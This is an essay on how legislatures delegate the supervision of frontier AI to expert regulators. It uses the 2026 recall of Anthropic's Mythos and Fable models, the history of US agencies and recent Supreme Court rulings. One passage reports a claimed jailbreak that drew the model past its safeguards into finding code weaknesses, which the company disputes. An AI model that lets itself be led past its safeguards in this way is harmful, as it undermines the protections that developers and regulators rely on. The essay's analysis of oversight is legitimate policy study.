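# Delegating technical judgement to AI regulators, and how legislatures keep control of it

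## Who supervises frontier AI, and what legislatures ask of them

Supervising frontier AI means testing the most capable general-purpose AI models, deciding which risks their developers may take, and enforcing that decision. Legislatures delegate almost all of this work, granting other bodies the power to make decisions they could have made themselves. They choose these bodies because the people in them usually understand the models far better than elected members do. Their expertise also creates a problem, because an expert who reports what a model can do is well placed to decide how much danger the public should accept.

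At the end of 2026, officials in Brussels and in some US states can penalise frontier developers, but the specialist testing bodies in Washington and London see new models only because developers agree to show them. The US Congress has passed no statute on frontier AI.

### How a test finding became a recall

In the second week of June 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, released Fable 5, a limited version of its stronger model Mythos 5. Only a few users had access to Mythos 5 because of its cyberattack abilities. According to Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, within days a researcher at Amazon reported a jailbreak, a way to get a model past its safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the Trump administration. On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, signed a letter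 requiring Anthropic to obtain a licence before any foreign national, including its own staff, could use either model. The company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everybody. The Associated Press, in *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026), called the controls the government's most significant step yet to restrict advanced models.

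The affair began with technical judgements, meaning experts' answers to questions of fact or method, about whether a technique bypassed the model's safeguards and whether it gave an attacker anything that other models would not. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a user asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The model found a few minor weaknesses, all already known, and Anthropic found that other public models could identify them without a bypass. The company also said that its own staff, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private firms had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before the launch, and that none had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had an interest in presenting the events this way. The government's side is harder to reconstruct. When Hoefer (2026) reviewed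 the evidence three days later in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, Lutnick's letter was not public and almost everything known was secondhand. One security researcher who had seen the work denied that it was a jailbreak. A report based on a single source attributed the order partly to a China-linked group's access to Mythos.

Even if everyone had agreed on all of those points, Lutnick would still have had to decide whether a narrow bypass justified taking a product away from hundreds of millions of people. That is a policy judgement, a choice about which risks, costs and benefits to accept, and for whom. Anthropic argued that the same standard, applied across the industry, would stop essentially all new releases. Repeating the test would not settle that argument. Lutnick first restricted the models. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos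 and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that he let a list of "trusted partners" have Mythos 5 back on 26 June, and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June after Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks in them.

Congress had no part in those eighteen days. In 2018 it had passed the Export Control Reform Act, which lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Lutnick relied on that Act and on a department regulation about foreign military intelligence. The law firm Mayer Brown, in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, considered it novel to treat a model as a controlled item, or access to a model as an export. The department had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. A bill then before Congress, the Remote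 Access Security Act, would have granted the power over remote access that Lutnick assumed he had. One of Anthropic's customers sued, arguing among other things that the directive went beyond the statute. Mayer Brown did accept that the models' reported abilities gave the department a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. Still, Congress passed the Act years before any chatbot was widely used, and Lutnick, a cabinet secretary acting on another company's tip, decided that it applied to one.

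### What a legislature hands over, and why

Most statutes, the laws a legislature passes, need somebody to carry them out. This is usually an agency, a government body with a staff, a budget and the powers the legislature has given it. Those powers may include rulemaking, the procedure by which an agency issues binding general rules. In the United States, the agency normally publishes a draft, takes comments from the public and then issues a final text. Car safety is a familiar example, and the Associated Press used it as a comparison in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Staff at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash cars with dummies in the seats into walls, share the data with the public and set national standards.

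Lutnick's letter went through none of this because it was an order to one company. Hoefer warned that such orders build up as precedents until they work like a rule, before anyone has defined one. A president can also issue executive orders telling agencies how to use powers they already hold. Such instructions are quick to write and easy to undo. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, President Trump replaced his predecessor's memorandum on AI in national security with his own in June 2026.

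Legislators oversee the powers they have delegated mainly through committees. At an oversight hearing, members question officials or company executives in public, and they can issue a subpoena, a legal demand for testimony or documents. A hearing can embarrass an agency head, but members have to pass another statute to change what the agency may lawfully do.

Legislatures delegate partly because they lack time. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft that two House members released on 4 June 2026, ran to 269 pages and covered jobs, cybersecurity and research as well as frontier models. Three weeks later, the House science committee approved ten AI bills in one session. Members working at that pace, who must also legislate on every other subject, will not have time to choose test protocols.

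Most legislators would not know how to judge an evaluation of an AI system. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on AI evaluation, gave the Associated Press the example of an AI agent that books a flight. Older methods checked only whether the agent had booked the right flight. An agent can do that and still make a huge mistake on the way, which an evaluator finds only by reading every step it took. A legislator who sees only a pass rate cannot tell which method produced it.

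Speed is another concern. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, complained in an essay quoted in Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) that legislation "moves very slowly" compared with AI. Any such law would regulate his company, but recent events support his point. On 2 June Trump gave officials 60 days to set up a testing scheme, and they finished on time. The House draft came out two days after his order and has not yet led to a statute.

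In an essay published two days before the directive against his company, Anthropic, Amodei argued that government should be able to block or reverse the release of a dangerous model. Anthropic's objection on 12 June was to how the government had acted. It wanted that power to rest on a transparent statutory process grounded in technical facts, which only a legislature can create.

### Who can only test, and who can compel

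The table lists the main bodies as they stand in December 2026.

| Body | Where it sits | What it can do to a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| CAISSI (formerly CAISI) | US Commerce Department | Test models by agreement and draft voluntary guidance |
| Scheme under Executive Order 14409 | National Security Agency and other federal bodies | Review models that developers choose to submit |
| Bureau of Industry and Security | US Commerce Department | Require export licences, though how far this reaches AI models is in dispute |
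| AI Security Institute | UK government | Test models by agreement and advise ministers |
| AI Office | European Commission | Demand documents and evaluate models; the Commission can restrict a model or fine its developer |
| Attorney General; Office of Emergency Services | California | The first can sue for penalties; the second receives incident reports |
| Department of Financial Services; Attorney General | New York | The first houses an oversight office; the second can sue for penalties |
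| Independent auditors | Illinois | Audit developers every year, as state law requires |

Over three years, the US body closest to a national AI tester has been called the AI Safety Institute (under President Biden), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The latest name matches an order of 29 September 2026 in which President Trump told the government to write "Super Intelligence" for "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows. The centre's parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes its mission in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* as making voluntary agreements with developers, running unclassified evaluations of dangerous capabilities, and helping with voluntary standards. None of these tasks would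 let the centre require a developer to hand over a model or punish anyone. In May, it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*).

The centre is also small and unsettled. The Associated Press put its funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. One director served for only days in April, the next served for a few months, and the head of NIST is now filling in. By August, members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. It still publishes on testing methods, and NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring how much a model's help improves what a person can do. But such a guide is of limited use to a legislator who wants to know how a particular model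 performed.

The centre's independence is in question too. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to a report relayed in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official said the reason was poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics who spoke to the Associated Press feared that political staff might soften or suppress findings. Others thought that being nearer the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could be right, but Congress would have little control either way, because it has never written the centre's duties on frontier models into statute.

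Executive Order 14409, the order of 2 June, set up a second voluntary channel. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) calls for classified tests of what models can do in cyber operations. The Director of the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, determines when a model scores high enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. Section 3(c) states that nothing in the scheme authorises mandatory licensing. Ten days after the order, Lutnick imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic under the 2018 statute, which that section did not affect.

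The secrecy matters for legislative control. A law's coverage threshold is the number above which its duties apply to a model or developer. Legislators set the thresholds in the state frontier laws as amounts of computing power, so anyone can look them up. An intelligence official sets the federal threshold using a classified test. Officials completed the wider framework by 1 August, but Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had seen no details before a briefing that month, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. The White House had still not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

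Britain's AI Security Institute has more money and a longer record, but no more power to make developers submit their models for testing. It helped to test Fable 5 before the June launch. By late September, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly going to withhold new models from it (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). According to other reports, the White House had asked them to do so until a US review was complete. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He conceded that a country relying on other people's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). Parliament could require developers to submit to tests as a condition of selling in Britain, but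 it has not done so.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts general-purpose models under the European Commission, whose AI Office supervises them. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Parliament and the member states' governments set these powers and the maximum fines in the Act, but the Commission decides whether a given model's risks call for using them.

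The American states have asked for less. California's S.B. 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties and creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee them. Illinois's S.B. 315 adds the first state requirement for yearly independent audits. Amodei, whose company supported all three, groups them as transparency legislation. The description fits California's law well, since it lets the attorney general penalize a developer for concealing a danger but not block a model's release because the model is dangerous.

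That leaves most decisions about release with the companies. Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI itself chose to release the model in stages in September, starting with selected cybersecurity customers. On 30 November Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed general release of new frontier models because its filters against misuse were not yet good enough, as quoted in Johnson (2026), *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, according to an Associated Press story carried by WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic's managers set the standard, judged the results and bore the cost, and they could have decided otherwise without breaking any federal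 law on frontier AI. The White House accord that several developers signed in September does not change this. Signatories promise internal controls, an oversight team, an outside evaluator and a board committee, but the accord names no common auditor or single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. In his November essay, Amodei suggested that Congress could empower CAISSI, which now tests by invitation, to determine when a pause is warranted. That would allow it to stop a company's work.

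### Where Congress stands

Congress has passed no frontier AI statute as of early December 2026. Every federal proposal is still a bill or a draft, including the FRONTIER Act, the most developed of the House bills. Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They take over in January 2027, when Hakeem Jeffries is set to become Speaker. He has promised to make AI regulation a priority, but his party has not agreed on whether to create a special AI committee. President Trump, a Republican, can veto the bills they pass. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports support in both parties for compulsory safety frameworks, but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain under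 divided government. Democrats have already promised many investigations, which do not need the president's signature.

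## How expert agencies grew, and how courts have cut back their power

In the 1880s Congress had to choose between writing detailed rules for the railways itself and creating a body of specialists with the power to regulate them. It now faces much the same choice over frontier AI. Congress chose specialists for the railways, and over the next hundred years it usually did the same when a new technology or an economic crisis became too much for legislators to manage. Judges resisted at first, then worked out ways to supervise agencies without redoing their technical work. Since 2022 the Supreme Court has dismantled parts of that arrangement, and its rulings limit the kind of AI regulator that Congress can create.

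### The railway commissions

American railway track in operation grew from 9,000 miles in 1850 to 166,000 in 1890. Farmers and merchants complained that railways charged some customers and towns unfairly, but judges and state legislators had no good way to work out a fair rate for a particular line. Accidents exposed a similar weakness. On 26 August 1871 a locomotive ran into a standing passenger train at Revere, near Boston, and killed 29 people. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026), a legal scholar's history of American agencies, recounts that the railway was liable for negligence, yet investigators found that it had broken no law.

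Massachusetts had set up the first expert railway commission two years before the crash, in 1869. It employed specialists who could work with the industry's own statistics, accounts and telegraph. Other states followed, but none could control rates on journeys beyond its borders, and in 1886 the Supreme Court confirmed that limit in the *Wabash* case. A year later Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC). Its five members served fixed terms, came from both parties and could lose their posts only for cause. They could compel testimony, examine a railway's books and demand reports in a uniform format. These reports provided the first national picture of how the railways operated.

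Congress had required rates to be "reasonable and just" and had let the ICC set aside rates that were not. The ICC assumed that it could also fix future railway rates. The Supreme Court rejected this in May 1897 in *Interstate Commerce Commission v. Cincinnati, New Orleans and Texas Pacific Railway Company*. It held that prescribing rates was a legislative power that Congress had not expressly granted to the ICC, and that the ICC could not reach the same result indirectly by judging past rates and then asking a court to enforce its view for the future. The Court stood by that decision in November in *Interstate Commerce Commission v. Alabama Midland Railway Company*. Justice John Marshall Harlan protested in dissent that the ICC had lost the authority "to do anything of an effective character". The ICC won only one appeal to the Supreme Court between 1897 and 1906, according to the encyclopedia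 entry *Interstate Commerce Commission v. Cincinnati, New Orleans & Texas Pacific Railway*.

Congress responded by explicitly giving the ICC the power to decide what railways could charge, through the Hepburn Act of 1906 and the Mann-Elkins Act of 1910. Judges accepted this but continued to review the ICC's orders. In 1910 the Supreme Court said that it would not question the wisdom of an order unless the order was arbitrary. In 1913 it said that it would check the ICC's record to see whether the commissioners had enough evidence and had treated the parties fairly.

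### Weber's warning and Landis's defence

The German parliament of the same period had far less control over its officials. In *Parlament und Regierung im neugeordneten Deutschland*, an essay on parliament and government in a reformed Germany, the sociologist Max Weber (1918) attributed this to the power officials draw from two kinds of knowledge. They have technical training, which most members of parliament lack, and they know the facts of each case, because their staff collect them and keep the files. Members cannot acquire those facts by studying harder, and official secrecy gives officials a monopoly on them. Unless members can get the facts without the officials' help, they remain amateurs who can complain about the administration but cannot prove it wrong. Weber wanted the Reichstag to have a right of inquiry, so that its committees could obtain files and question officials under oath.

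Weber had the First World War in mind. The Harper's article *Weber Official Secrets and Bureaucratic Warfare* (2009) summarises his view that officials used secrecy mostly to hide their own foolish, corrupt or criminal conduct, and that this habit helped to lose the war. He accepted that a government needs some secrets. His distinction is still useful because the two kinds of knowledge call for different remedies. A legislature can hire people with technical training, but they can do little if the facts are classified. The National Security Agency's test for which AI models count as "covered" is classified.

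American reformers of the 1930s worried that the government knew too little. By 1933 more than 13 million Americans were out of work, and President Franklin Roosevelt and Congress created over 20 agencies in two years. Staff at the new Social Security system used punched cards to register 26 million workers in four months. Officials at the Agricultural Adjustment Administration used statistical surveys to set crop quotas for millions of farmers, and an individual farmer had little hope of challenging the calculations.

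James Landis, who had chaired one of the new agencies, the Securities and Exchange Commission, defended them in *The Administrative Process* (1938). Justice Neil Gorsuch discusses the book at length in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court's ruling on the President's power to fire commissioners. Landis thought a "simple tripartite form of government", with separate legislative, executive and judicial branches, was inadequate for modern problems. He argued that turning a far-reaching statute into working regulation took "expertness", which he thought came from technically skilled specialists. He also thought those specialists needed to be able to make rules, enforce them and decide disputes, and he was willing to give them "whatever power might be required to achieve the desired results". He acknowledged that this was in tension with the Constitution and with democratic control.

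Gorsuch quotes Landis as an opponent and picks his boldest lines. He also groups Landis with Woodrow Wilson, who as a young professor in 1887 compared public involvement in administration to "a rustic" handling delicate machinery. But one of Gorsuch's historical examples does weaken Landis's case. William Humphrey, a former congressman, joined the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 1925. His main qualifications seem to have been loyalty to the Republican Party and close links with timber companies that had suffered bad publicity from an FTC investigation. If politicians choose commissioners like Humphrey, protecting them from dismissal preserves political influence as much as expertise. However, one poor appointment is weak evidence about the economists and lawyers who worked under him, and Landis mostly had their knowledge in mind.

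Roosevelt fired Humphrey from the FTC in 1933 because he wanted someone more sympathetic to the New Deal. Humphrey contested his dismissal but died before the case ended. In 1935 the Supreme Court ruled in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* that Congress could forbid a President to dismiss FTC commissioners without cause. The ruling delighted Landis and infuriated Roosevelt. It made delegation safer for Congress. Landis had seen that giving broad powers to officials whom the President could fire risked "merely increasing" the President's power, and he later noticed that the broadest grants tended to go to independent agencies.

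### How procedure took the place of substance

In 1935 the Supreme Court twice struck down parts of Roosevelt's main industrial statute under the nondelegation doctrine, holding that Congress had handed over legislative power with too little guidance. By 1944 the Court had retreated, and it upheld wartime price controls under a grant of power that would probably have failed nine years earlier. It still requires Congress to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, but it has not struck down a statute under that test since the New Deal.

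That left a great deal of power with officials whose work judges did not feel able to assess. Congress responded with the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which still governs most federal agencies. It divides their work into rulemaking and adjudication, sets steps for each, requires agencies to publish information, and lets people affected by a decision challenge it in court. A farmer who challenged a quota still could not expect a judge to recalculate it, but the judge could check whether officials had followed the required steps and had evidence for their decision.

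In the 1960s and 1970s, Congress passed laws on air, water, workplace safety and nuclear power that asked agencies to decide what concentration of lead endangers health, or how reliable a reactor's containment must be. Members could not write good answers into a statute, and any number they chose might be out of date within a few years. Staff at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used computer models to predict how pollution would spread, and their predictions could bind a factory owner even when scientists disputed the models' assumptions.

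Courts responded by examining agencies' reasoning more closely. Two Supreme Court cases, one in 1971 about a highway through a Memphis park and one in 1983 about car safety, required agencies to show that they had considered the relevant factors, looked at reasonable alternatives and explained any change of policy. This became known as "hard look" review. The Court generally deferred to agencies on technical predictions. In 1983 it let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission assume that permanently stored nuclear waste would have no significant effect on the environment, even though this depended on how future technology would develop.

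*Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984) extended judicial deference to agencies' interpretations of the law. The Clean Air Act regulated every new "stationary source" of pollution, and the parties disagreed about whether that could mean a whole plant or had to mean each piece of equipment in it. The Court held that if Congress had not directly addressed the question, judges should accept any reasonable reading by the agency. Justice John Paul Stevens, who wrote the opinion, reportedly told his colleagues, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." For the next forty years, when a statute was unclear, whoever ran the agency could usually choose among its reasonable readings.

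### The capability-accountability trap

Caputo thinks that the railway, New Deal and computer eras followed the same pattern, which he calls the "capability-accountability trap". He defines capability as a government's ability to process information, coordinate and act at the scale a problem requires. Accountability covers both democratic control and legality, meaning that officials stay within the law. He connects the two through "scrutability", or how well outsiders can understand what an agency has done. To hold an agency to account, outsiders need to follow the evidence and trade-offs behind a decision and know who was responsible for it.

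When a new technology creates problems too complex or fast-moving for legislators and judges, the legislature creates an expert body. Its staff get better at the job by specialising, but their decisions become harder for anyone else to follow. Eventually judges and legislators can't tell whether a decision is right, so they check instead that the agency had authority, kept a record, gave reasons and disclosed its information. These checks restrain officials, but an agency can pass all of them and still make a bad decision.

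Procedural requirements have also accumulated, so agencies must now satisfy those of all three eras at once. Caputo's example is a recent revision of the air quality standard for fine particles, in which the EPA took three years to change one number. Its staff had to process 700,000 comments, and they wrote a 200-page preamble to the rule, although the statute requires only a "concise general statement" of reasons. Companies that can pay lawyers and scientists to work through such a record gain influence that an asthmatic child's parents do not have. The procedures that Congress and the courts added to make agencies answerable also make them slower and harder to understand.

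Caputo concedes in a footnote that other historians explain the same events differently. Elizabeth Sanders traces the ICC to decades of campaigning by farmers, who had already won railway laws in several states. Stephen Skowronek attributes the New Deal to coalition politics as much as to practical need. Thomas Merrill finds deregulatory politics and judges' ideology behind *Chevron*. These accounts explain the timing of Congress's and the Court's actions better than complexity does. Railways had baffled state legislators for a generation before the ICC was created in 1887. Congress acted just after a court ruling on state powers, when angry farmers were demanding a federal law. Complexity better explains the form of the response, a standing body of specialists with a right to inspect companies' books. Caputo says he is identifying a pattern, not offering a full explanation, and the pattern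 holds up fairly well on those terms.

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Caputo treats such capture as something complexity makes possible, but capture could equally cause complexity, since firms that profit from a complicated system will pay to keep it complicated. His own example of tax software companies lobbying against simpler tax filing suggests this. Clearer explanations should help a good deal if Congress fails to control an agency because members cannot understand its work, but much less if members understand it well enough and hear mainly from the regulated companies.

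Caputo also uses the trap to explain why the Supreme Court has turned against agencies. He thinks the justices are trying to shrink government to something they can understand, or at least to make clear who is responsible for it. He doubts that partisanship fully explains the change, because Republican presidents have appointed a majority of the Court since 1970 and the conservative justice Antonin Scalia championed *Chevron*. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because in 1984 deference helped the agencies of a Republican president who wanted less regulation. Caputo's theory also accommodates contrary cases rather easily, since he says the Court reduces complexity both when it restricts an agency and when it defers to one.

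### What four recent rulings moved

*West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) concerned a plan to cut carbon emissions partly by shifting electricity generation away from coal. The EPA relied on general language in the Clean Air Act. The Court held that a power of such economic and political significance needs clear authorisation from Congress, a rule known as the major questions doctrine. The agency could no longer read a large new power into an old statute. Formally, the decision to grant such a power went to Congress, but judges decide which questions are major and whether the authorisation is clear enough. Anthropic's customer made a related argument in its suit over Howard Lutnick's order.

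In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*. Judges must now find the best reading of a statute for themselves, even when its words are ambiguous. In dissent, Justice Elena Kagan warned that the ruling would give courts power over "all manner of scientific and technical judgments" and over policy choices. But agencies keep a good deal of discretion. Sohoni (2025) points out in *Chevron's Legacy* that an agency's interpretation can still be "especially informative" when it rests on facts within the agency's expertise, and that judges must uphold a decision that falls within a power Congress delegated. She cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who would be surprised if courts struck down only 3 or 4 percent more agency decisions and shocked if the increase reached 30 or 40 percent.

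In *Loper Bright as Jurisprudence*, Desai (2025) expects the *Loper Bright* ruling to change little. He reads it mainly as a statement of the principle that courts have the last word on law. Judges still know less than agencies about technical subjects and have no more time to study them, so he thinks they will often defer to agencies without calling it deference. This is plausible for routine rules, but less reassuring for a new regulator whose first important rules would almost certainly be challenged in court.

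An AI regulator's discretion will depend heavily on how Congress words its grant of power. Hickman and Wildermuth (2025), in *Harmonizing Delegation and Deference After Loper Bright*, distinguish statutes that tell an agency to settle a particular matter from those that only let it make whatever rules it needs to carry out an Act. They propose that judges review rules made under the first type only for reasoned decision-making, and use independent judgement on rules made under the second. Under this approach, if Congress told an AI regulator to define "frontier model" by rule and to revise the definition as models change, the regulator would have real discretion over the coverage threshold. If Congress left the term undefined and added only a general rulemaking clause, a judge would probably decide what it meant.

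The next year, the Court declined to go much further. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), challengers attacked the Federal Communications Commission's power to set charges that pay for phone and internet subsidies, hoping the justices would revive the nondelegation doctrine. The Court instead applied the old intelligible-principle test and upheld the statute. A future Congress can still give an AI regulator broad instructions, as long as they are clear.

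*Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, gave the President more control over agency leaders. In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He didn't give a cause that met the statute's requirements, but told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The Supreme Court sided with him by six votes to three and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one President, who must be able to remove anyone exercising it for him, so that voters know whom to blame when officials use it badly.

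The ruling decided only the FTC's case, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the President can probably now dismiss members of dozens of similar commissions at will. The exception is the Federal Reserve. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that, on the same day, the justices ruled 5–4 that Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, could stay in her job while her case continues. It is not settled how much protection this gives the Fed. The Congressional Research Service reads the Cook ruling as upholding the governors' protection from dismissal, while Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, describes a narrow finding that the administration had not let Cook argue her case.

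Under Roberts's opinion, an agency exercises executive power when it makes binding rules for private parties, decides cases against them or sues them for the government. A commission that could fine AI developers or block a release would do at least one of these things, so the President could almost certainly remove its members at will. Roberts left more room for a body that only investigates and informs. He wrote that Congress may set up independent agencies to assist with its own functions, as long as they do not exercise the President's power. If a model-testing body reported to Congress, Congress might therefore be able to protect its members from at-will removal, but the body would have to leave enforcement to others.

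### Does the power go back to Congress?

Supporters of these rulings often argue that they return power to elected legislators. Gorsuch gives one of the fuller versions of this argument in his *Slaughter* concurrence. The Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress, he argues, yet unelected FTC commissioners in effect make law when they decide under a vague statute which business practices are "unfair or deceptive". In his view, judges can stop this by insisting that Congress itself make the rules that govern private conduct and grant any extraordinary power clearly. Members of Congress then have to settle the unanswered questions in public and defend the result to voters.

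Congress holds the legislative power, but legal historians disagree about how freely early Congresses delegated it. If legislators deliberately leave a threshold to experts because they expect it to change every year, a judge who reads that grant of authority narrowly is overriding Congress's choice, even if the judge claims to be protecting Congress's power.

Power taken from an agency does not always go to Congress. In *West Virginia*, the EPA's plan failed and the matter went back to legislators. Under *Loper Bright*, a matter need not return to them, because a judge who rejects the agency's reading supplies another, which takes effect immediately. Hickman and Wildermuth see the Court reclaiming power that it held until at least the 1950s, with only "a nod toward" strengthening Congress, though they avoid the phrase "power grab", which many critics used.

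*Slaughter* fits the argument worst, because the FTC keeps every power Congress gave it and the President now controls the people who use them. Gorsuch, who voted with the majority, says that the "fourth branch's powers still exist" but have been reassigned to the President. Even Roberts's reasoning implies a loss for Congress. He observed that commissioners whom a President could not fire tended to pay more attention to Congress, and he treated that influence as something legislators had no right to. In dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor accused the Court of a "bait and switch", because Congress had granted these powers over 90 years on the understanding that their holders would be partly independent. Balls & Strikes, a commentary site critical of the Court, adds that the justices kept the power to curb any presidential action they dislike.

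Congress might still act once judges force the question on it. The best evidence for this comes from the railways. The Supreme Court ruled in 1897 that Congress had not given the ICC the power to set rates, and Congress granted that power nine years later. For most of that time, the ICC could do little about rates. Caputo doubts that today's Congress would manage as well, because requiring clear statutes does not make members any better at anticipating technical problems or building a majority.

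It is even harder for Congress to take power back. Congress can delegate power with a simple majority and the President's signature, but a President who benefits from that power will probably veto a bill to remove it, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Gorsuch calls this a ratchet. He argues that the Court should respond by enforcing the limits on delegation that it has mostly left unused. That would take power away from Presidents, but judges would again decide how much power Congress could delegate to anyone.

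Congress keeps some leverage over agencies. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress can abolish or reorganise them, and that the Senate can refuse to confirm nominees. A new statute could also require a quorum before a commission acts, or enough votes that at least one member from the minority party must agree, though either rule could leave the commission unable to act quickly or at all. Members of Congress used to have a simpler safeguard, a clause that let them cancel an agency's decision without the President's consent, until the Supreme Court struck it down in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). The first statute for a new AI regulator is especially important because adding a limit later may require the agreement of a President who by then controls the regulator.

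## Where technical judgement ends and policy judgement begins

A statute can leave technical judgements to a regulator and keep policy judgements, about which risks to accept, for elected members. This works only if people can tell the two apart. As a rough test, a disagreement is technical if better evidence could settle it. In the dispute over Anthropic's models, rerunning the jailbreak could have shown whether it worked, but not whether it justified withdrawing a product.

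The test works for easy cases. Much of a regulator's daily work is harder to classify because it looks like measurement but depends on what someone thinks is worth protecting.

### Hard cases

Specialists can best judge whether a set of hacking exercises predicts what a model could do to a real company's network. But somebody has to decide first that hacking should be measured. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, examines a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June 2026. The framework limits "safety" to cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, and AI that speeds up its own development, leaving out fraud, discrimination, privacy and job losses. Khan considers this the most consequential framing choice in the document, defensible because catastrophes lie in those areas but also convenient for the company. If a testing body may choose its own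 benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing models), its staff make a smaller version of that choice whenever they decide what to test.

The Director of the National Security Agency faces a different difficulty in setting the threshold score for the classified cyber test of covered frontier models. Measuring a model's score is technical. A lower threshold catches more dangerous models but also delays more harmless ones. Specialists can estimate how many dangerous models a given threshold would miss and how many harmless ones it would delay. But deciding how many harmless models it is worth delaying to catch one dangerous one is a policy judgement, and specialists cannot make it from the test data alone.

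Testers also have to decide how much uncertainty to report. Suppose a team spends two weeks trying to get a model to help with a biological weapon, and fails. Both "we found no dangerous capability" and "we cannot rule out a capability that a larger team would find" may be true, but a minister who reads only the first will probably act differently from one who reads only the second.

Deciding how much risk is acceptable is a policy judgement, although officials often express it as a number. Douglas (2000) reports in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that US regulators set the limit for chemicals that damage DNA at a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million. Toxicologists can estimate whether a dose meets that limit, but regulators chose the limit rather than deriving it from an experiment. The duties on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability in OpenAI's framework all depend on the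 phrase "severe risk", which Khan points out the company never defines. Congress can define the phrase, as the FRONTIER Act does for acceptable risk mitigation, or leave its meaning to whoever applies it.

### The argument from inductive risk

It would be convenient if experts could establish the facts first and hand them over before anyone weighed the consequences. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that they cannot, because they have to weigh consequences in order to establish a fact at all. His argument has four premises and a conclusion:

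1. Scientists, in their work as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis.
3. To accept a hypothesis, a scientist must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how serious, ethically, a mistake would be.
5. So scientists make value judgements in their work as scientists.

Rudner compared a drug that might contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with a batch of machine-stamped belt buckles that might be defective. An inspector should want much stronger evidence before passing the drug. He also wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had required that the first atomic explosion would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever framed the question that way.

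Rudner wanted to show that scientists must make value judgements within scientific method itself. He thought it was weak to argue, as earlier writers had, that scientists have human prejudices or choose problems according to their values, since a critic could answer that these things happen outside the method. In statistics, the step that no scientist can skip is choosing a significance level. A researcher who uses the customary 5% level accepts a one-in-twenty chance of announcing an effect when there is none, and Rudner quoted a textbook's admission that there was "nothing sacred" about the usual levels.

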